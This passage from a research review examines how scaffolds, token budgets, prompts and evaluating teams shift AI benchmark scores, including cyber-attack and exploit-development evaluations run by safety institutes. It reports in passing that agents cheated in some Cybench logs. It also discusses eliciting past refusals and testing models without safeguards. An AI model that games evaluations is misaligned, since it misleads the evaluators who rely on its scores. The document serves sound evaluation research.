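Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The three Anthropic models fitted this prediction at Level 1, where the widest gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap in the experiment. A logistic mixed model confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models, but not in the predicted direction, and Starace rejected the hypothesis.

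That rejection depends heavily on ReAct and its different tools, so the last column, which excludes ReAct, is a cleaner test of structure. In that column, Opus's gap shrinks to 1 point while Haiku's stays at 26. Nearly all of Opus's apparent sensitivity could therefore come from having a web browser instead of a search tool. Without ReAct, the results look more like the original prediction, although Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit it well.

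Software errors add to the uncertainty. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not read, which caused 314 attempts to fail, all of them using Anthropic models with the two planning scaffolds. The table leaves these attempts out, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That may be too generous, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed earlier web links from the conversation, which is more likely on long, difficult questions. If the failed attempts count as wrong answers, Opus's 28-point gap falls to 14. After these and a few other failures, 5,907 attempts finished, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete.

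Chance also inflates the widest gap, which is the highest of three scores minus the lowest. Even three identical scaffolds would rarely score exactly the same, so the gap would almost always be above zero. If each scaffold made 258 independent attempts with an 80% chance of success on each, the expected gap from chance alone would be about 4 points. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 points is not much larger than that, but the Anthropic gaps are far too large for chance to explain.

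Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, contrary to the registered plan, because the costs were unpredictable. People who want the best result would normally leave it on, and the experiment can't show whether the scaffold would matter less with reasoning enabled.

A gap of this size also occurs outside GAIA. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software-engineering benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with more.

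### Scaffolds and safety behaviour

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras found a much smaller average effect. His experiment measured safety behaviour rather than capability, using four benchmarks that test whether a model avoids biased answers, avoids common misconceptions, refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and resists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A high score therefore indicates safer behaviour and doesn't show whether the model could carry out an attack.

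Gringras tested six models in four configurations. In the simplest, the model answered directly. The second used ReAct, and in the third, one agent criticised another's answer. The fourth, map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave each part to a separate call to the model and combined the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

On average, models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. The ReAct and critic scaffolds each lowered that rate by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

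The 0.5% understates how much scaffolds matter, partly because the noise in individual passes and failures makes every percentage in this analysis small. Differences between the models' average scores explained only 1.5% of the variance, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained as much. Averaging also cancels out effects that go in opposite directions. Map-reduce lowered scores on the misconceptions benchmark by 19 points but raised them on the refusal benchmark by about 8. On sycophancy, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so its average effect was close to zero.

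Part of the map-reduce effect came from a change to the questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras reran 200 questions from two of the benchmarks with the options restored. This recovered 40% to 91% of the lost points for four models, but none for Llama 4.

In a separate experiment on answer format, he gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. On the open-ended versions, the models scored about 5 points higher on bias and 20 points higher on sycophancy, but 9 points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test included as a capability check. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and marking.

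Marking errors can look like scaffold effects too. While testing three commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on a set of factual questions. The marking program searched each reply for a standalone capital letter, so it recorded a reply beginning "I can determine that..." as option I. One framework encouraged long replies, and the other encouraged single letters. Correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points.

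The experiment's generalizability coefficient of 0.251 has a very wide interval and also depends on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0.00 with the data before exclusions. An earlier account of the same experiment, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a coefficient of 0.000 and a format effect on bias of 16 points, compared with about 5 points in the revised paper.

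Gringras built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and acknowledges that this could have favoured it. When Opus is excluded from the average, the loss from map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Larger token budgets

In METR's 2024 study, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Newer models continue to improve far beyond that on cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues analysed results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still solving more tasks as they approached the limit. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size required about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

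These experiments use one long attempt to score the agent at every token budget. The researchers record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, then count the attempt as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one. Random differences between runs therefore can't distort the comparison. But the method guarantees that scores never fall as the budget rises, and its small-budget scores come from agents that had no reason to use fewer tokens. METR, which used the same method, wanted to try agents that know their budget and can plan around it.

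Changing only the elicitation can move scores enough to change a description of what AI can do. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the task length at that success rate rose to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

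In their six-model experiment, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores on five benchmarks outside cyber security at the budget evaluators normally use and at a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
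| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were low partly because they were measured from the large token budgets that evaluators already use for them. When AISI instead measured the effect of raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on these two benchmarks rose by about 25%.

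Letting the model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, including by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 when it did not. Whether an evaluation should provide that feedback depends on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone with a difficult factual question may have no way to check the answer.

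### Biology and autonomy

None of these experiments includes a hazardous-biology task. The closest is HealthBench, where the larger budget made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend on what the model already knows, that the language model marking the answers may have been unable to recognise further improvement, or that the scaffold may have been unsuitable. The models had no tools for this benchmark, so the result can't show what access to scientific databases or software would add.

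Splitting the same budget into ten short attempts did help, raising the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. But this counts the best of the ten attempts, and a novice trying to make a weapon might not be able to tell which one that was, though an expert might.

For autonomy, the closest evidence is AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens, which it based partly on 211 METR software tasks. A task that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needed millions, and the trend implies that a week's work would need billions. AISI compared different tasks rather than giving the same agents different budgets, so this was not a controlled experiment. In its earlier work on cyber tasks, AISI noted evidence from METR that the gains from very large budgets might not extend to all software engineering.

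### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers summarise their results. Starace's 28 points is the widest gap for the most sensitive model, while Gringras's 0.8 and 7.3 points are averages over all models and benchmarks. Switching from ReAct to planner-actor-rater added an average of about 15 points across Starace's five models at Level 2. Gringras's widest gap is 47.5 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on the misconceptions benchmark, well above any gap in Starace's experiment.

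The tasks also differ in how much a scaffold can help. A GAIA question may require a dozen searches and calculations, so an agent that recovers well from a failed search has an advantage. Most of Gringras's questions can be answered in one step, and his agents had no web access. Even with ReAct, which is designed for tool use, the model called a tool in only about a quarter of attempts. Map-reduce had a larger effect because it removed information the model needed. AISI sees a similar pattern with token budgets, which help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

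The size of the gap also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Adding a scaffold can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it, so a deliberately crude one would make almost any model look sensitive to elicitation. METR started from a reasonable scaffold and tried to improve it, so its 8-point figure measures the gain from further effort. Starace compared three standard designs without tuning them for particular models, so his figures are closer to the loss an evaluator risks by picking the wrong design.

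A model's starting score also limits the effect of elicitation. AISI reports that the recent models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest capture-the-flag tasks within 2.5 million tokens. More tokens could hardly raise their scores on those tasks, though they might raise scores a lot on harder ones.

### From general benchmarks to hazardous tasks

General benchmarks can reveal scaffold faults that would also affect hazardous tasks, such as losing part of the question, running out of tokens or crashing on long conversations. They are also cheaper and safer to run, and outside researchers can repeat the work. They can show that elicitation alone can move a current model's score by 20 or 30 points, which is reason enough not to trust a comparison between two models tested with different scaffolds.

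These results can't be used to correct a dangerous-capability score, partly because of refusals. In Starace's experiment, content filters stopped 28 attempts, all on the same two questions, but a test about weapons could trigger them constantly. On such a test, the best scaffold for GAIA might matter less than a prompt or fine-tuning that stops the model from refusing.

The speed of feedback also differs between hazards. An attack on a computer network can succeed or fail within seconds, but many plans in biology can be checked only in a laboratory, over days or weeks. The large gains from extra tokens in cyber security are therefore weak evidence of similar gains in biology, and HealthBench, which tests medical advice, is weak evidence against them.

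Percentage-point effects don't carry over to tasks that the model rarely solves. Opus 4.7 rose from 56% to 84% on GAIA, but the same change in log-odds would take a model from 5% to only about 18% on a harder set of tasks. Even this conversion assumes that a scaffold that helps with web research helps equally with, for example, finding a flaw in a server. Only an experiment on the hazardous tasks themselves could test that assumption.

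## Can the effects be separated in results that already exist?

Public leaderboards hold results for many pairings of models and scaffolds, which together form an unplanned, incomplete crossed design. Analysts have used these results to show that scores depend heavily on both the model and the scaffold, but the results are much weaker evidence of what a model would have scored with a different scaffold.

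### Connected results

An analyst can compare two models that never ran with the same scaffold, as long as other results link them. Suppose a leaderboard contains these invented scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | not tested |
| Model B | 40% | 55% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Model B ran with both scaffolds and scored 15 points higher with scaffold 2. If scaffold 2 helps every model equally, model C would have scored 35% with scaffold 1, between A's and B's scores. Results are connected when a chain of shared models or scaffolds joins them. Without B's 55%, the chain would break, and no calculation could show whether C's 50% came from a good model or a good scaffold.

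Hardy and colleagues prove that connected results determine every difference between models and between scaffolds if there is no interaction. An interaction can change how the models rank. If 10 of model B's 15 points came from an unusually good fit with scaffold 2, then C would have scored 45% with scaffold 1 and would be ahead of B. To detect such an interaction, the analyst needs several models that ran with both scaffolds.

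A Bayesian analysis combines the data with prior assumptions about how large each effect is likely to be, so the software produces an estimate even when nothing connects the results. That estimate comes from the assumptions, and the software's output may not show that the link is missing.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues applied generalizability theory to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests agents on web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service. The data cover 29,923 attempts on nine benchmarks by 54 models with 13 scaffolds, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Eleven of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. The benchmarks are linked mainly by nine models that ran on all of them and one general-purpose scaffold that ran on eight. The ninth benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, shares a scaffold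 only with AssistantBench.

For each benchmark, they fitted a Bayesian version of the logistic mixed model, with terms for task, model, scaffold and each pair of these. They then calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks model-scaffold pairs and how reliably it ranks models alone.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for pairs | Reliability for models | Reliability for models with unlimited tasks |
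|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

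Reliability is always high for model-scaffold pairs, from 0.935 to 0.994, but ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Both sets of figures come from the same scores. They differ because the fit between a model and a scaffold counts as error only when ranking the models alone. The Online-Mind2Web ranking is therefore reliable for choosing a finished web-browsing agent, but not for ranking the underlying models.

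Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947, respectively) because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Usually one was a generalist and another was built for that benchmark, so the estimates mostly describe the contrast between those two types.

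On some benchmarks, few models ran with more than one scaffold. USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, has 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 model-scaffold pairings, so only one model can have run with both. Its figure of 0.375 must therefore depend heavily on the prior assumptions. SciCode's figure of 0.811 also needs caution, because every model scored below 10% on the benchmark and the log-odds scale magnifies small differences near zero.

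Scaffolds also affected which tasks a model solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model, although neither clearly had the larger effect on overall scores. Evaluators using two scaffolds with the same average score could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model can do a specific dangerous task.

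The adjusted model rankings matched results from four other benchmarks more closely than rankings based on simple average scores did. Rank agreement averaged 0.789 for the adjusted rankings and 0.463 for the simple averages, on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that the adjustment captured real differences between the models. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was large enough to rule out chance.

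### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of these model rankings by at most about 0.10. The reason is visible in the formula. Let M be the variance between models, MT the interaction between model and task, MS the interaction between model and scaffold, and R the remainder. With n tasks and k scaffolds:

reliability for models = M / (M + MT/n + MS/k + R/(n × k))

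General differences in task difficulty and scaffold quality don't appear, because they cancel out of a ranking as team effects do. As n grows, MT/n and R/(n × k) shrink towards zero, but MS/k doesn't change. The limit is:

reliability with unlimited tasks = M / (M + MS/k)

Adding tasks measures more precisely how well each model works with the scaffolds tested. That measurement includes any lucky fit between a model and a scaffold, and averaging out that fit requires more scaffolds.

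With one scaffold, the limit is M / (M + MS), which is also the agreement between two scaffolds when tasks are unlimited. The published figures match this. On Online-Mind2Web the limit is 0.153 and the agreement is 0.151, so the reliabilities in the table evidently describe rankings made with one scaffold. A limit of 0.153 means MS is about 5.5 times M. Four scaffolds would raise the limit to 1 / (1 + 5.5/4), or about 0.42, and reaching 0.8 would take about 22. On τ-bench Airline, where the interaction is smaller, two scaffolds would raise the limit from 0.669 to 0.80. All the uncertainty in the estimates carries over to these projections.

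The mathematics implies a limit, but the figure of 0.10 is specific to these nine benchmarks, which already have between 33 and 307 tasks. The largest gain, 0.097, is on τ-bench Airline, which has 50 tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation built from a handful of long simulated attacks could gain much more from extra tasks, because MT/n would still be large.

The same number of tasks could also be spread over more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. They found a similar pattern in the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks that nine models attempted with four scaffolds. But pooling measures general ability across different kinds of work. To find out which model is better at hacking, an evaluator would have to pool several hacking benchmarks. The Harbor Index can't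 be used for this because it has only two tasks from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Hardy and colleagues excluded every benchmark with fewer than three tasks.

These figures all concern rankings. The absolute reliability of the scores was lower on every benchmark and close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard has too little signal for reliable absolute scores, which are needed for comparison with a danger threshold.

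### The SWE-bench leaderboard

The Princeton leaderboard is unusually orderly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar separation in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, using results from SWE-bench Verified, where outside teams submit their own agents' solutions to 500 real software problems. Only 61 of the 134 submissions identified a single usable model, so the other 54% were excluded. The remaining submissions covered 34 scaffolds and 30 models but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings. To estimate both effects together, they used a smaller connected core of 10 scaffolds, 7 models and 20 pairings.

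The same model's score varied widely between scaffolds. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of eight scaffolds solved 99 more tasks than the worst, a gap of about 20 percentage points. That is more than twice the 8.8-point spread among the leaderboard's top thirty entries. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of tasks solved ranged from 168 to 317 across nine scaffolds.

The comparison with the top thirty somewhat overstates the scaffold effect. Those thirty entries were selected for high scores, so they are bound to be close together, while the eight Claude 4 Sonnet entries include both weak and strong scaffolds. Repeat submissions give a better comparison. Five pairings of model and scaffold were submitted more than once, and their scores typically differed by 27 tasks, compared with a typical gap of 78 between the best and worst scaffolds for the same model. Even repeat submissions can vary widely,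 though. Three submissions of one scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all under the same name, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. That rise of 116 tasks is larger than the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether one scaffold's advantage over another stays the same when the model changes. In six of nine comparisons, it changed by more than the choice of tasks could explain, after correcting for multiple tests. In two cases, the order of the scaffolds reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the difference shifted by 76 and 83 tasks. They conclude that no fixed correction for the scaffold could recover a ranking of models from these submissions. But they treat each submission's score as fixed, and each change they measure combines results from four pairings of model and scaffold. If repeat submissions typically differ by 27 tasks,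 the smallest change they describe in detail, 44 tasks, could easily reflect which versions the teams happened to submit.

### How much does the interaction matter?

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), a more optimistic analysis, used some of the same data. It gave each model and each scaffold one ability score and added the two, with no interaction, to predict whether an agent would solve a given coding task. This made it possible to combine several leaderboards that shared models and scaffolds but had few pairings of model and scaffold in common.

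The analysis then predicted results for pairings it had never seen. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave a success a higher probability than a failure 93.0% of the time, close to the 94.9% for an analysis that had seen every result. In a separate test, allowing models to differ in their sensitivity to scaffolds brought no improvement.

This is weaker evidence against interaction than it looks. Such predictions depend mostly on task difficulty, and a method that used only how often other agents solved each task reached 85.2%. An analysis can predict most individual attempts correctly and still rank two models wrongly with a particular scaffold. A close fit to average scores can also mislead. Liu and colleagues' own additive analysis explained 98.9% of the variation in their connected core, but it had 16 adjustable parameters to fit 20 numbers.

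Additive scores may be good enough to fill in a missing leaderboard entry, but a decision about one model requires evidence about how that model interacts with scaffolds. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption of additivity may fail as developers increasingly train models together with specialised scaffolds.

### Why the estimates are not causal

The causal effect of a scaffold is how much a model's score would change if only the scaffold changed. On most leaderboards, the team that builds the scaffold also chooses the model. The team may adjust its prompts and tools to that model for weeks, then try a second model once for comparison.

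In the invented example, suppose the team behind scaffold 2 spent a month tuning it for model B and an afternoon running C. The results would still be connected, but B's 15-point gain would combine the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the month's tuning, which C never received. Subtracting 15 points from C's score would therefore make C look worse than it is.

Teams also choose which results to submit, and they have little reason to publish a pairing of model and scaffold that failed. The missing pairings are therefore probably worse than the published ones, which would lead an analyst to underestimate how badly some models and scaffolds fit together. Most submissions also report a single run, so it is hard to tell whether a score is due to luck or to how well the model and scaffold fit.

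A scaffold can also have an advantage unrelated to its design. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that the official few-shot scaffold for τ-bench shows the model worked examples that overlap with the airline test. That scaffold is one of three in Hardy and colleagues' τ-bench Airline data. Their statistical model would include any benefit from the leak in the scaffold effect or the interaction.

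The Princeton leaderboard avoids some of these problems by testing agents on a standard platform, but Hardy and colleagues say their data do not support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

### What a controlled experiment adds

In a controlled experiment, the researcher runs every model with the same version of each scaffold, so a team's preferences can't determine the pairings. The researcher also applies the same limits to every run and reports failures as well as successes. Liu and colleagues say such an experiment would be decisive for SWE-bench, but leave it to future work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this design for scientific tasks and remarks that researchers rarely measure directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

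*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a small example with three models and four scaffolds on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing only one software setting between runs moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which no leaderboard could have shown as clearly. The order of the models is less certain, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by a single task with three of the scaffolds, and a lead that small could disappear on a second run.

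Controlling which elicitation method is used with each model removes the bias that comes from choosing the two together, but it doesn't make a small sample informative. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had results for 92 of its 96 planned combinations, and its reliability estimate was still too uncertain to be useful.

### Dangerous-capability results in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, which often include dangerous-capability evaluations. We know of no published analysis that separates model effects from scaffold effects in these results.

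The statistical tools are available. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework for evaluation data from AISI. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that evaluators still rarely use statistical models of this kind.

The larger obstacle is that each developer mainly tests its own models with its own scaffolds, often on private tasks, so few results link one developer's tests to another's. A developer may also change its scaffold from one model to the next, which confounds model and scaffold effects even within its own results. Linking two developers' results would require both to test the same model on the same tasks, or an outside evaluator to repeat both developers' tests.

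Incomplete reporting makes it hard to use even the links that exist. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards the evaluators failed to bypass. The problem extends beyond system cards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 101,843 results for 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting. To separate the effects, an analyst would need at least the exact model, the scaffold and its version, the token budget, the number of attempts and the result for each task. Although SWE-bench publishes the result for every task, Liu and colleagues had to exclude more than half of the entries because those entries didn't clearly identify the model.

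## What happens when several teams test the same model?

In the few published cases where separate teams scored one model on the same tasks, their results often differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. Some of these gaps closed once the teams compared their code. Others arose because some teams had put more work into their prompts.

### The pilot of November 2024

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports a pilot in which government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The tests measured general abilities, and the institutes ran them to learn how to test jointly rather than to learn about the model.

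On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore still reported 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways, and they set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

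On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, each institute deliberately wrote its own prompts. The US scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when the model gives more of the correct answer and adds less to it. The US institute had asked the model to reason before answering, given it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. None of the institutes had made a mistake, so debugging couldn't close this gap.

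The pilot used only one model, so it can't show whether the US prompts would have helped other models equally. In terms of the additive model, each institute's score combines its team effect and its interaction with Llama.

### What a team adds besides its scaffold

Two teams with the same scaffold can still get different scores, partly because one has more time or knows the model better. When CAISI, the successor to the US institute in the pilot, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it used a prompt from the developer for the mathematics questions. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so a team that hadn't looked for it would have underestimated the model.

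Knowledge of the subject also helps teams interpret results, not just write prompts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the network ran in nine languages to see whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. In Telugu, some agents failed because they converted a person's name back into the Roman alphabet, so it no longer matched the name stored in the test software. Telugu speakers at Canada's institute spotted the problem. A team that couldn't read the transcripts might have concluded that the agents were unable to do the task.

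Teams also run their own infrastructure. CAISI downloads open models and runs them on its own servers, which can introduce faults that a developer's service wouldn't have. To check for them, it first reproduces some of the developer's published results on simple question-and-answer tests. It also has to choose which version of a model to run. For GLM-5.2, it chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users.

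After the runs, a team has to decide which successes are genuine. CAISI found cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and a team that doesn't read its transcripts would count those successes in the score. CAISI uses a language model to search the logs, and the search became more reliable when that model could see each task's intended solution. CAISI expects that people will still need to inspect some transcripts.

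Many tasks have no flag to check, so the score depends on someone's judgement. In the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore did the main runs and participants from other countries judged the transcripts in their own languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two language models that judged the same transcripts disagreed with the human verdicts about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. Two teams could therefore report quite different safety scores from identical transcripts.

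Some disagreements arise simply because the teams tested different models under one name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to testers who had used an earlier version.

### The joint exercise on hacking tasks

The cybersecurity part of the same exercise came closer to a crossed design. AISI led it and published a summary in July 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. A national team could include several groups. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five research organisations that contributed to Australia's part in the exercise.

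The institutes tested two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All the institutes started from the same baseline, with ten attempts at each task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to a command line and Python. They also set the same temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each institute then varied different settings, one at a time.

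Model E tended to score higher than Model F, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly. The choice of benchmark affected scores much more than the choice of model or any setting did.

Two alternative prompts, which asked for more explicit reasoning or added a worked example, lowered scores on Intercode:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | Lead of Model E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 |
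| Extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 |

The gap between the models nearly halved with one of the prompts. But a statistical analysis of both benchmarks together found no significant effect of the prompt, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

Temperature was the only setting with a clear effect. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little. This looks like an interaction between model and temperature, but Model F was also restricted to choosing each token from a short list of likely ones, and Model E was not. Seah and colleagues suggest that this restriction may have reduced the effect of temperature on Model F. Their list of key findings and AISI's summary both reverse the two models and attribute the decline to Model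 F, so a team relying on the summary would take more care over the wrong model's temperature.

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but raising the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. In 55% of its attempts, it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that hits the limit would succeed with more tokens. The result doesn't carry over to newer models, which kept improving far beyond that limit.

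Removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools lowered scores only slightly, because the models found workarounds, such as running commands from inside Python.

Faults in the virtual machines (the simulated computers the agents worked on) may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. On one task, both models failed all ten attempts, and the machine couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. On another, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong name for a file.

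The keyword search can't show how many failures the faults caused. A phrase such as "Timeout" can also appear when a model writes a slow program, and Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. But if the faults hurt Model F more than Model E, part of Model E's lead would reflect how well it coped with broken machines. Comparing institutes wouldn't reveal this, because they shared the same tasks and much of the same software, so a fault such as a misnamed file would lower scores at all of them.

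The exercise doesn't show how closely the institutes' results agreed, because Seah and colleagues don't give separate scores for each institute. Their statistical analysis includes tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but has no term for the institute. Since different institutes varied different settings, a difference between institutes could look like the effect of a setting.

Separate baseline scores for each of the three institutes on each of the two models, with ten attempts per combination, could have shown how much results vary when teams try to follow the same instructions. They would have revealed little about differences in elicitation skill, because the institutes had agreed on the elicitation in advance. The network has since turned to written guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the network's first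 such document, which covers how to make evaluations comparable, improve elicitation and keep useful logs.

### Developers and outside evaluators

ExploitBench results allow a rough comparison of two models and two sources of scores on a dangerous capability. In the benchmark, an agent receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, for steps that range from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the program.

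The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports leaderboard scores of 9.90 out of 16 for Claude Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. CAISI later ran the benchmark with its own version of the software and reported scores as a percentage of available points. The table converts the leaderboard scores to percentages, assuming the two measures are equivalent.

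| | Leaderboard | CAISI | CAISI's difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 61.9% | 57.2% | −4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.4% | 40.7% | +6.3 |
| Average of the two | 48.2% | 49.0% | +0.8 |
| Lead of Mythos Preview (points) | 27.4 | 16.5 | −10.9 |

The two sources' averages are almost identical, but their figures for Mythos Preview's lead differ by 11 points. A team effect that shifted every score equally couldn't produce this pattern. The differences are also too large to be noise in CAISI's scores, which have a margin of error of about 1 point.

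The leaderboard column probably combines scores from more than one team. Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself, then gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Because Anthropic knows its models well, it may have elicited better performance from Mythos Preview than an outside team would have.

GPT-5.5's higher score with CAISI may instead come from a difference in safeguards. CAISI tested versions of both models without the developers' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If those safeguards were active when GPT-5.5 ran for the leaderboard, they could have lowered its score there.

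The software used to run the models could also contribute. The leaderboard scores in the table come from runs in which the models received occasional prompts to keep going, and CAISI used a similar feature. Without those prompts, Mythos Preview scored 9.55. GPT-5.5 scored 4.30 when it ran unaided in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *ExploitBench* (2026) concludes that the scaffold affects some models more than others.

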